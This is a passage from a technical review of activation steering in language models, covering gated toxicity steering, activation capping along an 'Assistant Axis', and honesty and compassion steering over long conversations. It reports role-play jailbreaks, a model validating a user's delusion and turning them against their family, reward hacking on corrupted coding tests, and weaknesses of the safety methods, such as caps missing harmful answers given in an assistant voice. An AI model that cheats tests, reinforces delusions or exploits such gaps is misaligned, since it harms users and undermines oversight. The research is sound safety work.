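At p = 0.5, the model gets 90% of the toxicity effect it gets at p = 0.9, but only 43% of the fear effect. Toxicity is evidently easy to reduce with this vector, and steering every token at the calibrated strength is more than is needed. A sparse gate can therefore seem well designed when tested on toxicity only because it removes steering that had no further effect.

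Perplexity and repetition also fell as fewer tokens were steered, but lower strength would have had a similar effect. Eshraghi and colleagues describe p and the strength as substitutes, but they do not report a comparison between full strength on half of the tokens and half strength on all of them. In the approximation by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the damage from a small edit grows with the square of its strength. Steering a random half of the tokens at full strength would therefore do twice as much damage as steering all of them at half strength, although the average strength is the same. Random gating is best seen as a baseline that a selective gate has to beat.

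The position of the steered tokens seems to matter, probably because the first few words influence the tone of the rest. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the first 32 tokens, in a random 90% of the texts. This steered 27% of all tokens and lowered toxicity by 0.230, whereas steering nearly the same share of tokens at random lowered it by 0.193. Extending the window to 64 tokens doubled the amount of steering, but the total reduction in toxicity was only 0.232.

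A better test of whether a gate chooses well is to compare it with ungated steering that has the same side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this for a different behaviour, admitting ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. On questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, gated steering raised such admissions by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for ungated steering. Gating helped in every model, but the difference was large only in Qwen.

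Steering needs the right edit as well as the right tokens. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) steer maths solutions only where the model is unsure of its next token, typically 1% to 3% of the text. Their method raised accuracy by up to 1.1 points, while a fixed vector at every token lowered it. At the same few tokens, neither random directions nor a fixed direction brought an average gain.

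### Three rules that protect fluency

Eshraghi and colleagues apply three corrections in all their steering experiments, which affects how their fluency results should be read:

- Norm preservation rescales the steered activation to its original length.
- Clamping keeps the activation's component along the steering vector within a fixed range, here 0 to 40.
- A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already used.

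On part of the toxicity test with Gemma 2, the three rules together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repeated phrases by a factor of three. This is a larger improvement than most gates achieve. Eshraghi and colleagues say the rules don't weaken the steering because the same vector is added with or without them. That argument is unconvincing, since the first two rules change the edit after the vector is added.

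Norm preservation has its own drawback. In the toy example from the start, steering (2, 3, 6) at α = 3 gives (11, −3, 6), which has length 12.9. Scaling it back to length 7 gives roughly (6.0, −1.6, 3.3). The third number, which might track the topic, falls from 6 to 3.3 even though the steering vector did not change it.

### What toxicity scores leave out

A toxicity classifier scores the wording of a text, so it would rate clear, polite instructions for making a weapon as harmless, along with a refusal to give them. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals of unsafe and safe prompts separately, and a toxicity score can't replace either count. The DSAS and GAPS evaluations don't include refusal rates, so their results can't be compared with those for the Phi-3 gate.

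One of Eshraghi and colleagues' examples shows that the change can be shallow. The unsteered model continued a crude chat message with a profane complaint about being depressed. The steered model complained of being tired instead, and the toxicity score dropped from 0.17 to below 0.0001.

A model that produces gibberish can also get a low toxicity score. In the DSAS experiments, adding a difference-in-means vector at one unsuitable point inside the layers of the smaller Qwen model reduced toxicity to 0%, but perplexity was above 100 and MMLU accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. Toxicity scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of fluency. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a limited measure because a toxicity gate stays nearly shut on most of that text. It is weak evidence of how the model handles harmless conversations that use offensive words, such as a question about the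 history of a slur. Toxicity classifiers are also known to be biased against text that mentions identity groups, and a gate trained on similar labels could inherit that bias.

Steering away from a subject is also different from declining to discuss it. One DSAS experiment used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content and steered a model away from them, with 32 refusals as the target text. Given a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, none of the three versions steered with DSAS refused. One wrote about cheese, another about apples, a pear and oranges, and the third produced nonsense about numbered text files.

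## Activation capping: correcting drift in long conversations

The gates in DSAS and GAPS respond to toxic language, but a conversation can be harmful without any. For example, a chatbot might gently tell a lonely user that they need nobody else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) link some of these failures to persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual helpful character into another. They propose activation capping, which edits an activation only when it has moved too far from the model's normal assistant behaviour.

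They studied the open chat models Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), which are all larger than the models in most of the earlier cases.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

The axis is another difference in means, this time between a model's default character and many other characters.

1. Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and had a language model write five system prompts for each.
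2. They also collected 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It gave another 1,200 answers as itself.
4. A judge model checked whether each answer really expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that did, which gave a vector for each role.
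5. They subtracted the average role from the default character:

v = (mean activation as itself) − (mean of the fully played roles)

The projection of an activation on this axis measures how assistant-like the model currently is, and a falling projection is their measure of drift.

They had good reason to expect such an axis. In all three models, the direction along which the role vectors varied most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant lay almost at the evaluator end. This direction's alignment with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

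Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. Qwen3 normally gives its own name when a system prompt tells it to act as a debugger. When it was steered away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Very strong steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. Coding conversations kept the tested models close to the assistant persona, and writing help mostly did too. Conversations resembling therapy, and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, moved all three tested models away from it. Gemma 2 also drifted in some writing tasks, and Llama 3.3 drifted more in the philosophical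 conversations than in the therapy-like ones.

Grouping the individual user messages gave a more detailed picture.

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a particular author's voice |
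| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosure by a vulnerable user |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the most recent user message. The content of that message predicted the reply's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted how far the reply had moved from the one before (R² of 0.10). Much of the downward trend may therefore come from users' messages becoming more intense, and the evidence that the model itself gradually drifts is weak.

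If so, ordinary questions should reverse the drift, and in one conversation they did. A jailbreak had Qwen3 pose as a broker of inside information. After the user asked for several plain explanations, the projection returned to its normal range, and the model refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

To test whether drift leads to harm, the researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of role and question, then followed each with harmful requests. The model complied more often the further its first reply was from the assistant end of the axis. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Replies at the assistant end very rarely led to harm, but distance alone didn't make a character dangerous. An angel and a demon were about equally far from that end, and the demon complied more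 often.

### The capping rule

With the axis v scaled to length 1 and a threshold τ, the rule is

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Despite the name "cap", τ is a floor on the projection. If it is 3, the rule works as follows:

| Projection before | min(h · v − 3, 0) | Edit | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None | 5 |
| 2.9 | −0.1 | Add 0.1v | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | Add 2v | 3 |

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, −1), so the projection of h onto v is 1. Adding 2v gives (4.2, 0.6), whose projection is 3. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to v, so the rest of the information at that layer stays in place.

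The rule is a gate because the projection determines both whether to edit an activation and by how much. Capping therefore needs no second vector (which CAST requires), separate classifier, or prompts labeled as harmful. Activations just below the floor barely change, so the edit has no sudden jump there. MERA's rule for reducing errors has the same form but uses an error score instead of the Assistant Axis.

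Capping checks the activations at every token, so it stops editing them as soon as they return to the normal range. This suits conversations that move between distressing and ordinary subjects. But the check measures the model's character, not whether its output is harmful. If a model answers a dangerous request in its usual helpful voice, its projection may stay above the floor, and the cap would do nothing.

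### How high the floor is

Lu and colleagues set the floor from the projections of 912,000 responses per model, most of them written in an assigned role or with an assigned trait. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles over different ranges of adjacent layers, because capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once. The 25th percentile gave the best balance of safety and capability. They chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3 and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3, and report no capping results for Gemma 2.

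The floor at the 25th percentile is probably high, because the paper appears to count percentiles down from the assistant end of the axis. About three quarters of the sample would then fall below the floor. This reading would explain why the paper calls the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th. It would also explain why the default assistant's average lies near the 25th percentile, even though the assistant is at the top of the axis and most of the sample consists of other characters.

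Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour unchanged. But with a floor near the assistant's average, many tokens in ordinary replies could fall slightly below it and be edited. These edits would be small, and the paper does not report how often they happen.

### Harmful responses and capability

The main safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each combining a system prompt for a harmful character with a question for that character. The paper presents the test scores as charts, and a summary from DeepLearning.AI, *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, gives some of the numbers.

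| Model | Measure | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Harmful responses | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | Harmful responses | 65% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | GSM8K | 81% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | EQ-Bench | 83.1% | 84.1% |

Harmful responses fell by about half in both models. Lu and colleagues report a reduction of nearly 60%, but Anthropic's figure of roughly 50% fits these rates better. The capped models were still far from safe. Without a jailbreak, the three models had given harmful answers to at most 4.5% of similar questions.

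EQ-Bench measures emotional intelligence, and Lu and colleagues included it because they suspected capping might weaken such skills. The other two capability tests were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and IFEval. DeepLearning.AI reports that both models maintained their performance on all four tests but gives no figures for MMLU-Pro or IFEval.

A small loss in instruction following would be easy to miss. IFEval has 541 problems, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of more than 3 points. When choosing the layers and the floor, the researchers also added up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain in maths could offset a loss in instruction following. The 2-point gain on GSM8K is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions.

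They also chose the settings using the same tests whose results they report. This probably exaggerates the drop in harmful responses only modestly, since chance alone would produce a much smaller change than halving them. It matters more for the claim that capability didn't fall at all.

None of these tests measures refusals of safe requests, and none involves a long conversation. The best numerical evidence for capping therefore concerns jailbreaks in a single exchange. The evidence on drift over many turns consists of a few case studies.

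### A conversation replayed

In one case study, a simulated user talks to Qwen3 about AI consciousness and increasingly believes that they are developing a new theory of it. Qwen3 hedges at first. It denies being aware in the way the user is, but adds that it does more than match patterns. The user insists that they can feel something else happening.

As the user keeps pushing, Qwen3's projection on the Assistant Axis falls. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, the model replies, "You're not losing touch with reality," and then suggests that the user is close to something real. When the worried family comes up again, the model sides with the user against them and calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

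Lu and colleagues then sent the same user messages to the capped model. Its replies stayed measured about AI consciousness, did not reinforce the delusion and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Capping had similar effects in conversations where the uncapped models had encouraged isolation or failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts.

Part of this benefit may build up through the text of the conversation. The researchers tracked the projection at a middle layer, earlier than any layer they capped, and capping can't change activations in earlier layers. Yet in the replay of the insider-trading conversation, the projection stayed in the normal range. The difference must have come from the model's own words, since each capped reply becomes part of its later input.

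A replay with fixed user messages can't show how the user would have reacted to the capped model, because the later messages were answers to the uncapped model's encouragement. Someone who had received a cautious reply might have calmed down, argued harder or left for another chatbot. Lu and colleagues say that reusing the messages didn't dramatically disrupt the conversations, which makes the replay readable but doesn't show whether capping prevents the escalation.

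The case studies also have a selection problem, because they feature conversations that went wrong, and a second run without capping might have gone better too. The researchers could have let the simulated users respond to a capped model in all 400 conversations and compared the rates of harm. They could then also have measured repetition and loss of coherence over many turns, which the case studies don't address.

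### Role-play and fiction

One objection to capping is that people often want a model to leave its default character. Bards, ghosts and poets lie far from the assistant, and requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from it. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public demonstration of the method, labels the two ends of the scale "Role-Play" and "Assistant". A cap that prevents drift might also make a villain less convincing or a poem flatter.

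Lu and colleagues don't test this, and their benchmarks include no fiction. In one replay, the capped Qwen3 still took on the role of the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. This suggests that a capped model can play a part without adopting the character's morals, although one example doesn't show how well it plays the part.

The floor would pull the angel and the demon towards the assistant by about the same amount, although the demon is more likely to cause harm. A developer of a fiction app could lower the floor or turn capping off, but would lose some protection against jailbreaks that also work by assigning a character. A fairly simple experiment is still missing, in which readers would compare capped and uncapped stories without knowing which was which.

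Some movement away from the assistant may also be appropriate in emotional conversations, since a warm reply to someone in distress need not resemble an answer to a coding question. The steady EQ-Bench scores suggest that capping doesn't destroy the model's ability to write such replies, but the benchmark can't establish what a good reply to a vulnerable user would be.

### Later tests in other languages and on other behaviour

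The published floor may work only in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3's default character in 31 languages at the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. Its average was above the English floor only in English, so capping would change the model's ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages, most strongly in those with little text on the web. For a Swahili speaker, capping might steer the model most of the time, which is close to steering it all the time.

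Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default character in these languages is closer to role-playing, which could help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often in them. Alternatively, average activations may differ between languages for unrelated reasons, and some of that difference may happen to lie along the axis. Yoo and colleagues didn't test capping, so its effect on answers in these languages is unknown.

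The axis transferred across languages better than the floor did. In nine languages, steering towards the assistant cut harmful assistance under a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high steering strengths, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. A developer might therefore keep the English axis and set a separate floor for each language.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) also used capping against reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 coding problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They set a ceiling on the model's activations along a "hacking" direction, at one layer and for every token of its reasoning.

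The unsteered model cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the uncorrupted ones. Capping cut cheating to 3% or lower without significantly changing capability. Floors that pushed the model towards a set of written principles worked less well. The agent runs used to derive the vectors lasted up to 120 turns, so these results are better evidence for capping in long tasks than the 15-turn conversations are, although coding results are weak evidence about emotional drift.

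Two simpler methods did at least as well. Putting the written principles in the prompt cut cheating to 2%. Adding, at every token, a vector optimised for the purpose cut it to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary problems. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are more fragile over long contexts, which is plausible, but the result for the added vector shows that a good enough vector can preserve capability without a gate. Meek and colleagues also had to choose new thresholds for questions outside coding, as the language results would suggest.

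It is harder to say whether capping would help newer chat models. Lu and colleagues studied three models, none of them at the frontier, and turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash debate copies of themselves for 20 turns. Each model's replies settled into its own recognisable pattern, even when both copies had neutral roles. Long conversations evidently still change how newer models write, but Ko and Geiping measured text rather than activations, so the pattern may not be a drift away from the assistant persona.

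### Use in public models

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Anthropic reports using capping in a public product. Anthropic offers it as a research demonstration on Neuronpedia, where visitors can talk to the ordinary Llama 3.3 and a capped version side by side. Lu and colleagues call putting such methods into production an open challenge.

When the researchers ran their tests with vLLM, software designed for fast generation, scores were consistently 2% to 3% lower than with the slower program they used for the main results. This is a practical difficulty because the drop is about as large as the capability changes a developer would be trying to rule out.

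According to Meek and colleagues, developers already monitor production systems with probes that read activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime. Probes don't change the activations, so this doesn't show that anyone steers a public model for safety. Lu and colleagues suggest using the Assistant Axis in the same way, to measure drift in real time. A developer could then learn how often activations fall below the floor in real conversations before deciding whether to cap them.

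## Honesty and compassion steering over many turns

The evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from a few replayed case studies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, published in April 2026 and later revised, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion) towards honesty or compassion and scored each turn of conversations up to ten turns long.

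### Steering against a malicious system prompt

The attack is a system prompt rather than a harmful request from a user. The "dishonesty threat" instructs the model to deceive, and the "dismissiveness threat" instructs it to brush off people in distress. Steering has to restore the behaviour the model shows under a benign prompt. Anyone who knew the system prompt was malicious would delete it, but Herbster and colleagues use it as a stand-in for misalignment from other causes, such as harmful fine-tuning.

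To find a direction, they had the model answer the same messages under both kinds of prompt and averaged the activations over each answer. They trained a classifier on these averages to separate the good answers from the bad ones. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v̂, which in Llama 3.3 is close to the usual difference in means. The point along v̂ where the classifier's prediction switches between good and bad is the boundary m, which two of their three methods use as a gate.

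A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait (honesty or compassion) and separately for coherence. The coherence score covers grammar, fluency, structure and relevance, so a fluent wrong answer can score well.

### What each method does to the same token

Let ρ = h · v̂ be a token's projection on the direction. The average projections of good and bad answers are μ⁺ and μ⁻, and σ⁺ is the standard deviation for the good ones.

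Steer-With-Fixed-Coeff (SwFC) gives every token the same push, measured in units of the gap between the two averages:

h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v̂

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves tokens above the boundary alone and moves all the others to a single target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) has the same gate, but its push grows with the token's distance from the boundary:

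h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

At α = 1, StMP moves a token to its mirror image across the boundary. At α = 0.5, it would move the token to the boundary, as capping does.

Suppose μ⁻ = 0, μ⁺ = 4, σ⁺ = 1 and m = 2. With α = 1 for all three methods, the projections change as follows:

| Projection before | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
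| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Herbster and colleagues used much higher strengths for honesty in Llama 3.3: 4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. At those strengths, the token at 1.5 would move to 17.5, 40 and 5.5 respectively. StTP's target is 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. Because σ⁺ comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, this distance is less extreme than it sounds. Still, StTP moves a token just below the boundary a long way, while StMP moves it only slightly.

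### Trait scores and capability in Llama 3.3

The trait and coherence scores come from held-out sets of 112 honesty prompts and 40 compassion prompts. The unsteered model scores 82.2% on MMLU.

| Setting | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | 93 | 95 | | 81 | 94 | |
| Malicious prompt | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| SwFC | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
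| StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

Compassion steering works well, with StMP closing about four fifths of the gap between the malicious and benign prompts and losing almost nothing on MMLU. Honesty is harder to steer. StMP stays within about 3 points of the MMLU baseline but closes only 55% of the gap, while StTP closes 77% and loses 16 points on MMLU. Some of StMP's advantage on MMLU may come from steering less, so a fair comparison would first match the methods on honesty.

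Most of the honesty gain depends on steering the prompt's activations as well as the answer's. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens, honesty fell from 75 to 38 under SwFC and from 77 to 42 under StTP. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to write.

MT-Bench scores show a similar pattern. StMP's scores stay close to the unsteered score for both traits. StTP's scores stay close for compassion but fall for honesty, and SwFC's fall markedly at high strengths.

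On AlpacaEval, where the unsteered model scores 50%, StMP also holds up for both traits, while SwFC falls below the baseline. Herbster and colleagues give the clearest figures for a third trait, avoiding abusive language. At a strength of 3, SwFC raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, with a coherence score of 90.5. When applied three layers later at the same strength, it had an AlpacaEval win rate of 6%. StTP stayed between 44% and 51% and StMP between 49% and 53% at every strength tested. The coherence score evidently misses a lot of damage to ordinary answers, which matters because the paper's title includes the phrase "without sacrificing coherence".

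### Neutral tokens on the wrong side of the boundary

Honesty steering lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points with StTP and 13 points with SwFC, even though only StTP has a gate. Herbster and colleagues explain that in Llama 3.3, many neutral tokens project below the honesty boundary. The gate therefore allows steering on MMLU questions, where there is no dishonesty to correct.

The calibration left out neutral text, as with CAST and maths problems. Adding neutral text to the training data as a control, as DSAS does, might help.

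The boundary alone can't explain StTP's larger loss, because StMP uses the same boundary at the same layer and loses only 3 points. Its gate opens on the same tokens of an exam question, so the difference probably comes from how far each method moves them. If the neutral tokens lie just below the boundary, StMP barely moves them, while StTP moves them all the way to its distant target.

In Qwen3.6, StTP lost only about 0.6 points under honesty steering, which supports the view that the large loss is specific to Llama. But the gated methods also restored less honesty on Qwen3.6, where StTP scored 66 and StMP scored 54, compared with 80 for SwFC.

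The paper's first version reported that StTP kept all three benchmarks close to the baseline for both traits, and the revision still relies on that claim to interpret one experiment. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which some players must deceive the rest. The honest side's win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP. They attribute this to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, neither method caused a measurable loss of capability. The revised results no longer support this for StTP, so the StMP result is better evidence that honesty explains the change.

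The honesty vector also transferred to a model with a different fault. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, Llama 3.3 gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, even without a malicious system prompt. Using the original model's vector, StTP reduced this to 24.2% and StMP to 20.8%, so more than half of the misaligned answers remained.

### Turn by turn

In the long conversations, an unsteered copy of the model played the user. It could react to what the steered model wrote, whereas the user messages in the capping replays were fixed.

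In the compassion test, the user was an overwhelmed person seeking support over ten turns, numbered 0 to 9. Sentence reuse is the share of sentences that closely match one from an earlier turn. Repetition within a reply is the share of four-token sequences that occur more than once in it.

| Setting | Compassion, turn 0 to 9 | Coherence | Sentence reuse at turn 9 | Repetition within a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
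| Benign prompt, unsteered | 80 to 75 | Above 85 | 45% | Not reported |
| SwFC | 79 to 75 | 90 to 70 | 85% | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| StTP | 75 to 75 | Above 85 | 60% | Modest rise |
| StMP | 70 to 55 | Above 85 | 40% | Stable |

The last column comes from the revised version, with 40 conversations, and the others from the first version, with 20.

SwFC's replies become much more repetitive over the conversation, while its compassion score hardly changes. On the first turn, it has the highest compassion score of the three methods, good coherence and little repetition. By turn 9, almost a fifth of the four-token sequences in its replies are repeats, and 85% of the sentences resemble earlier ones. A developer who tracked only the compassion score would miss this repetition.

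Some reuse is normal, and even the unsteered model reaches 45%. This is partly because every turn adds sentences that a later one can match, and partly because comforting the same person for ten turns tends to produce the same phrases. StMP's reuse is slightly lower, at 40%, but its compassion score drops by 15 points over the conversation, so it may repeat fewer consoling phrases because its replies are less consoling. StTP's compassion score holds steady, but it has more reuse than the unsteered model.

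Honesty steering held up better over five turns. In the first version, the user made a different false claim each turn, on topics from ancient history to genetics. Honesty rose during the conversation under all three methods and reached about 70 by the last turn, compared with less than 8 under the malicious prompt alone. Coherence stayed above 90. SwFC again reused the most sentences, about 35% by the last turn.

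The revised version made this test harder. The model now plays someone responsible for a serious failure, such as publishing a live password key, and the user asks about one concealed detail per turn. Repetition within a reply stayed below 5% for every method. These conversations were half as long and each turn brought up something new, so the result doesn't show that honesty vectors harm fluency less than compassion vectors.

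### How cached activations carry steering forward

A model doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe how it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer. Attention uses the keys to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, then takes a weighted average of the values. This store is the key-value cache, and steering enters it as follows:

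1. The software edits a token's activation after layer 26, for example.
2. The layers above compute the token's keys and values from the edited activation and store them.
3. The next token reads these values through attention, so in those layers it picks up some of the earlier push in addition to its own.
4. Its keys and values then carry both effects forward to later tokens.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that small edits can compound in this way until the model is oversteered. They offer this as an intuition and don't measure the build-up. Their method avoids repeated edits by changing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt.

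A simple calculation suggests when the build-up should matter. Suppose that each edit adds a push of 1 and that attention passes on 30% of the average push on earlier tokens. The first token has a push of 1, the second has 1.3, and later ones approach

1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

The push levels off because attention averages rather than sums. If the software edits only 4% of tokens, the average push is about 0.06 and an unedited token inherits less than 0.02. Real models aren't linear, so an extra 43% could do disproportionate harm if the original push was already near the limit of what later layers can handle.

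Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested the sparse case. He steered Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) at paragraph breaks to shorten its reasoning on maths problems. He then fed 789 of the steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. The text was the same both times, so any change at an unedited token had to come through the cache.

Right after an edited break, the typical next token was 793 times as likely with the edit as without it. For all other tokens, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Cached edits therefore had almost no effect when they were this rare. SwFC makes an edit at every token, and nobody has published the same test for that case.

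A steered reply can also affect later turns through its text, because language models tend to copy phrases already in the conversation. One repetitive reply can therefore make the next one more likely to be repetitive. Herbster and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the cache's effect. They could have done so by reprocessing the earlier turns without steering and letting the model continue from there.

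The cache also limits what a gate can detect. StTP and StMP read the activation at the layer they edit, but the push inherited from the cache exists only in the layers above. Their gates can therefore respond to changes in the text but not to a build-up in the cache.

### Twenty turns on Qwen3

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) reported a longer test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Its method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), adds a vector to every token without a gate. It is meant to reduce side effects by removing from the vector unrelated content, such as the topic or style of the examples.

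CCS compares the target concept t with many other concepts at once. It measures how activations for each concept c spread around the overall mean μ_G, which gives a matrix S_c, and computes

A = S_t − r · (average S_c of the other concepts)

where r sets how strongly to penalise variation that the other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions along which the target varies a lot and the others vary little. CCS projects the target's displacement onto these directions:

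v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

In a check on ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The unprojected vector's score fell by 46%, while the CCS score fell by 12%.

The long test used 30 conversations per method, all with the same follow-up questions, and kept the cache throughout. A judge decided whether each reply expressed the target concept and whether it was fluent. The table compares the average over the first three turns with that over the last three. Linear-AcT is a rival method that reshapes activations to match those of the target concept.

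| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% to 50% | 65% to 13% | 36% to 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% to 59% | 83% to 76% | 52% to 37% |
| System prompt | 91% to 71% | 100% to 100% | 91% to 71% |
| CCS | 95% to 98% | 98% to 83% | 93% to 80% |

Under contrastive activation addition (CAA), the model keeps expressing the concept but starts repeating itself in loops. When steered by a system prompt instead, it stays fluent but gradually stops following the instruction. Xenos and colleagues gave that instruction only once, so repeating it every few turns might have prevented much of the decline.

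At the start, only 65% of CAA's replies were fluent. The researchers chose each method's strength using the first turn alone, and a weaker vector might have lasted longer. CAA's collapse is far too large to be noise, but the 9-point lead of CCS over the system prompt at the end is uncertain because the test used 30 conversations and only five concepts.

CCS steers every token and leaves every edit in the cache. It lost 15 points of fluency, but most of its replies are still fluent after 20 turns. This suggests that a cleaner vector can prevent much of the damage that gates are meant to prevent.

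The five concepts, which include textures, islands and mathematical operations, are not safety behaviours. The model had to keep working them into its replies whatever the user asked. A model can be honest without repeatedly mentioning a particular topic, so steering for honesty may degrade the text less. The test shows how additive steering can fail over 20 turns, but its percentages poorly predict how a refusal or honesty vector would perform.

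### When only one direction collapses

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered ten-turn conversations with vectors for personal values. One vector steers from security (safety, order and stability) towards self-direction (independence), and reversing its sign steers the other way. They also tested a soft gate, which weakens the steering on activations that already point in the intended direction. The table gives average coherence, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the simulated user favoured the value being steered towards. In cells with two numbers, the first is for CAA and the second for the gated version.

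| Model | Unsteered | Towards self-direction | Towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B) | 83.5 | 87.7 / 84.1 | 25.0 / 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92.9 | 91.0 / 92.9 | 28.5 / 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 93.1 | 92.5 / 93.1 | 79.3 / 84.2 |

Steering towards security drove the two smaller models into repetitive loops, while steering towards self-direction did almost no harm. Without the gate, CAA adds a vector of the same length in both cases, and it enters the cache in the same way, so the collapse must depend on the vector's direction as well as on accumulation. The gate helped in all three models, but Liscio and colleagues conclude that it delays the breakdown rather than preventing it.

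Steering can also fade instead of breaking the text, as StMP's falling compassion score suggests. *DIAL* (2026) reports that the overall score of a steering method trained only on single requests fell to 0.75 by turn 10. Adding one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation.

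## Broad tests: answer quality, instruction following and unintended effects on safety

Most evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own methods, usually on one or two behaviours. In 2026 several groups ran broader tests, mostly of methods designed by others. Some compared steering with asking the model to behave differently. Others checked whether steering vectors made for ordinary purposes, such as reducing needless refusals, weaken a model's safety.

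### Automatic feature steering against a prompt

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A developer describes a behaviour, such as being funny, in words. Auto Steer then writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature.

The test covered 14 behaviours, including humour, concision and being misleading, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Two Llama models had to write out their reasoning before answering, which gave a judge model text to grade for coherence and the requested behaviour, each on a five-point scale.

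| Model | Setting | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Neither | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

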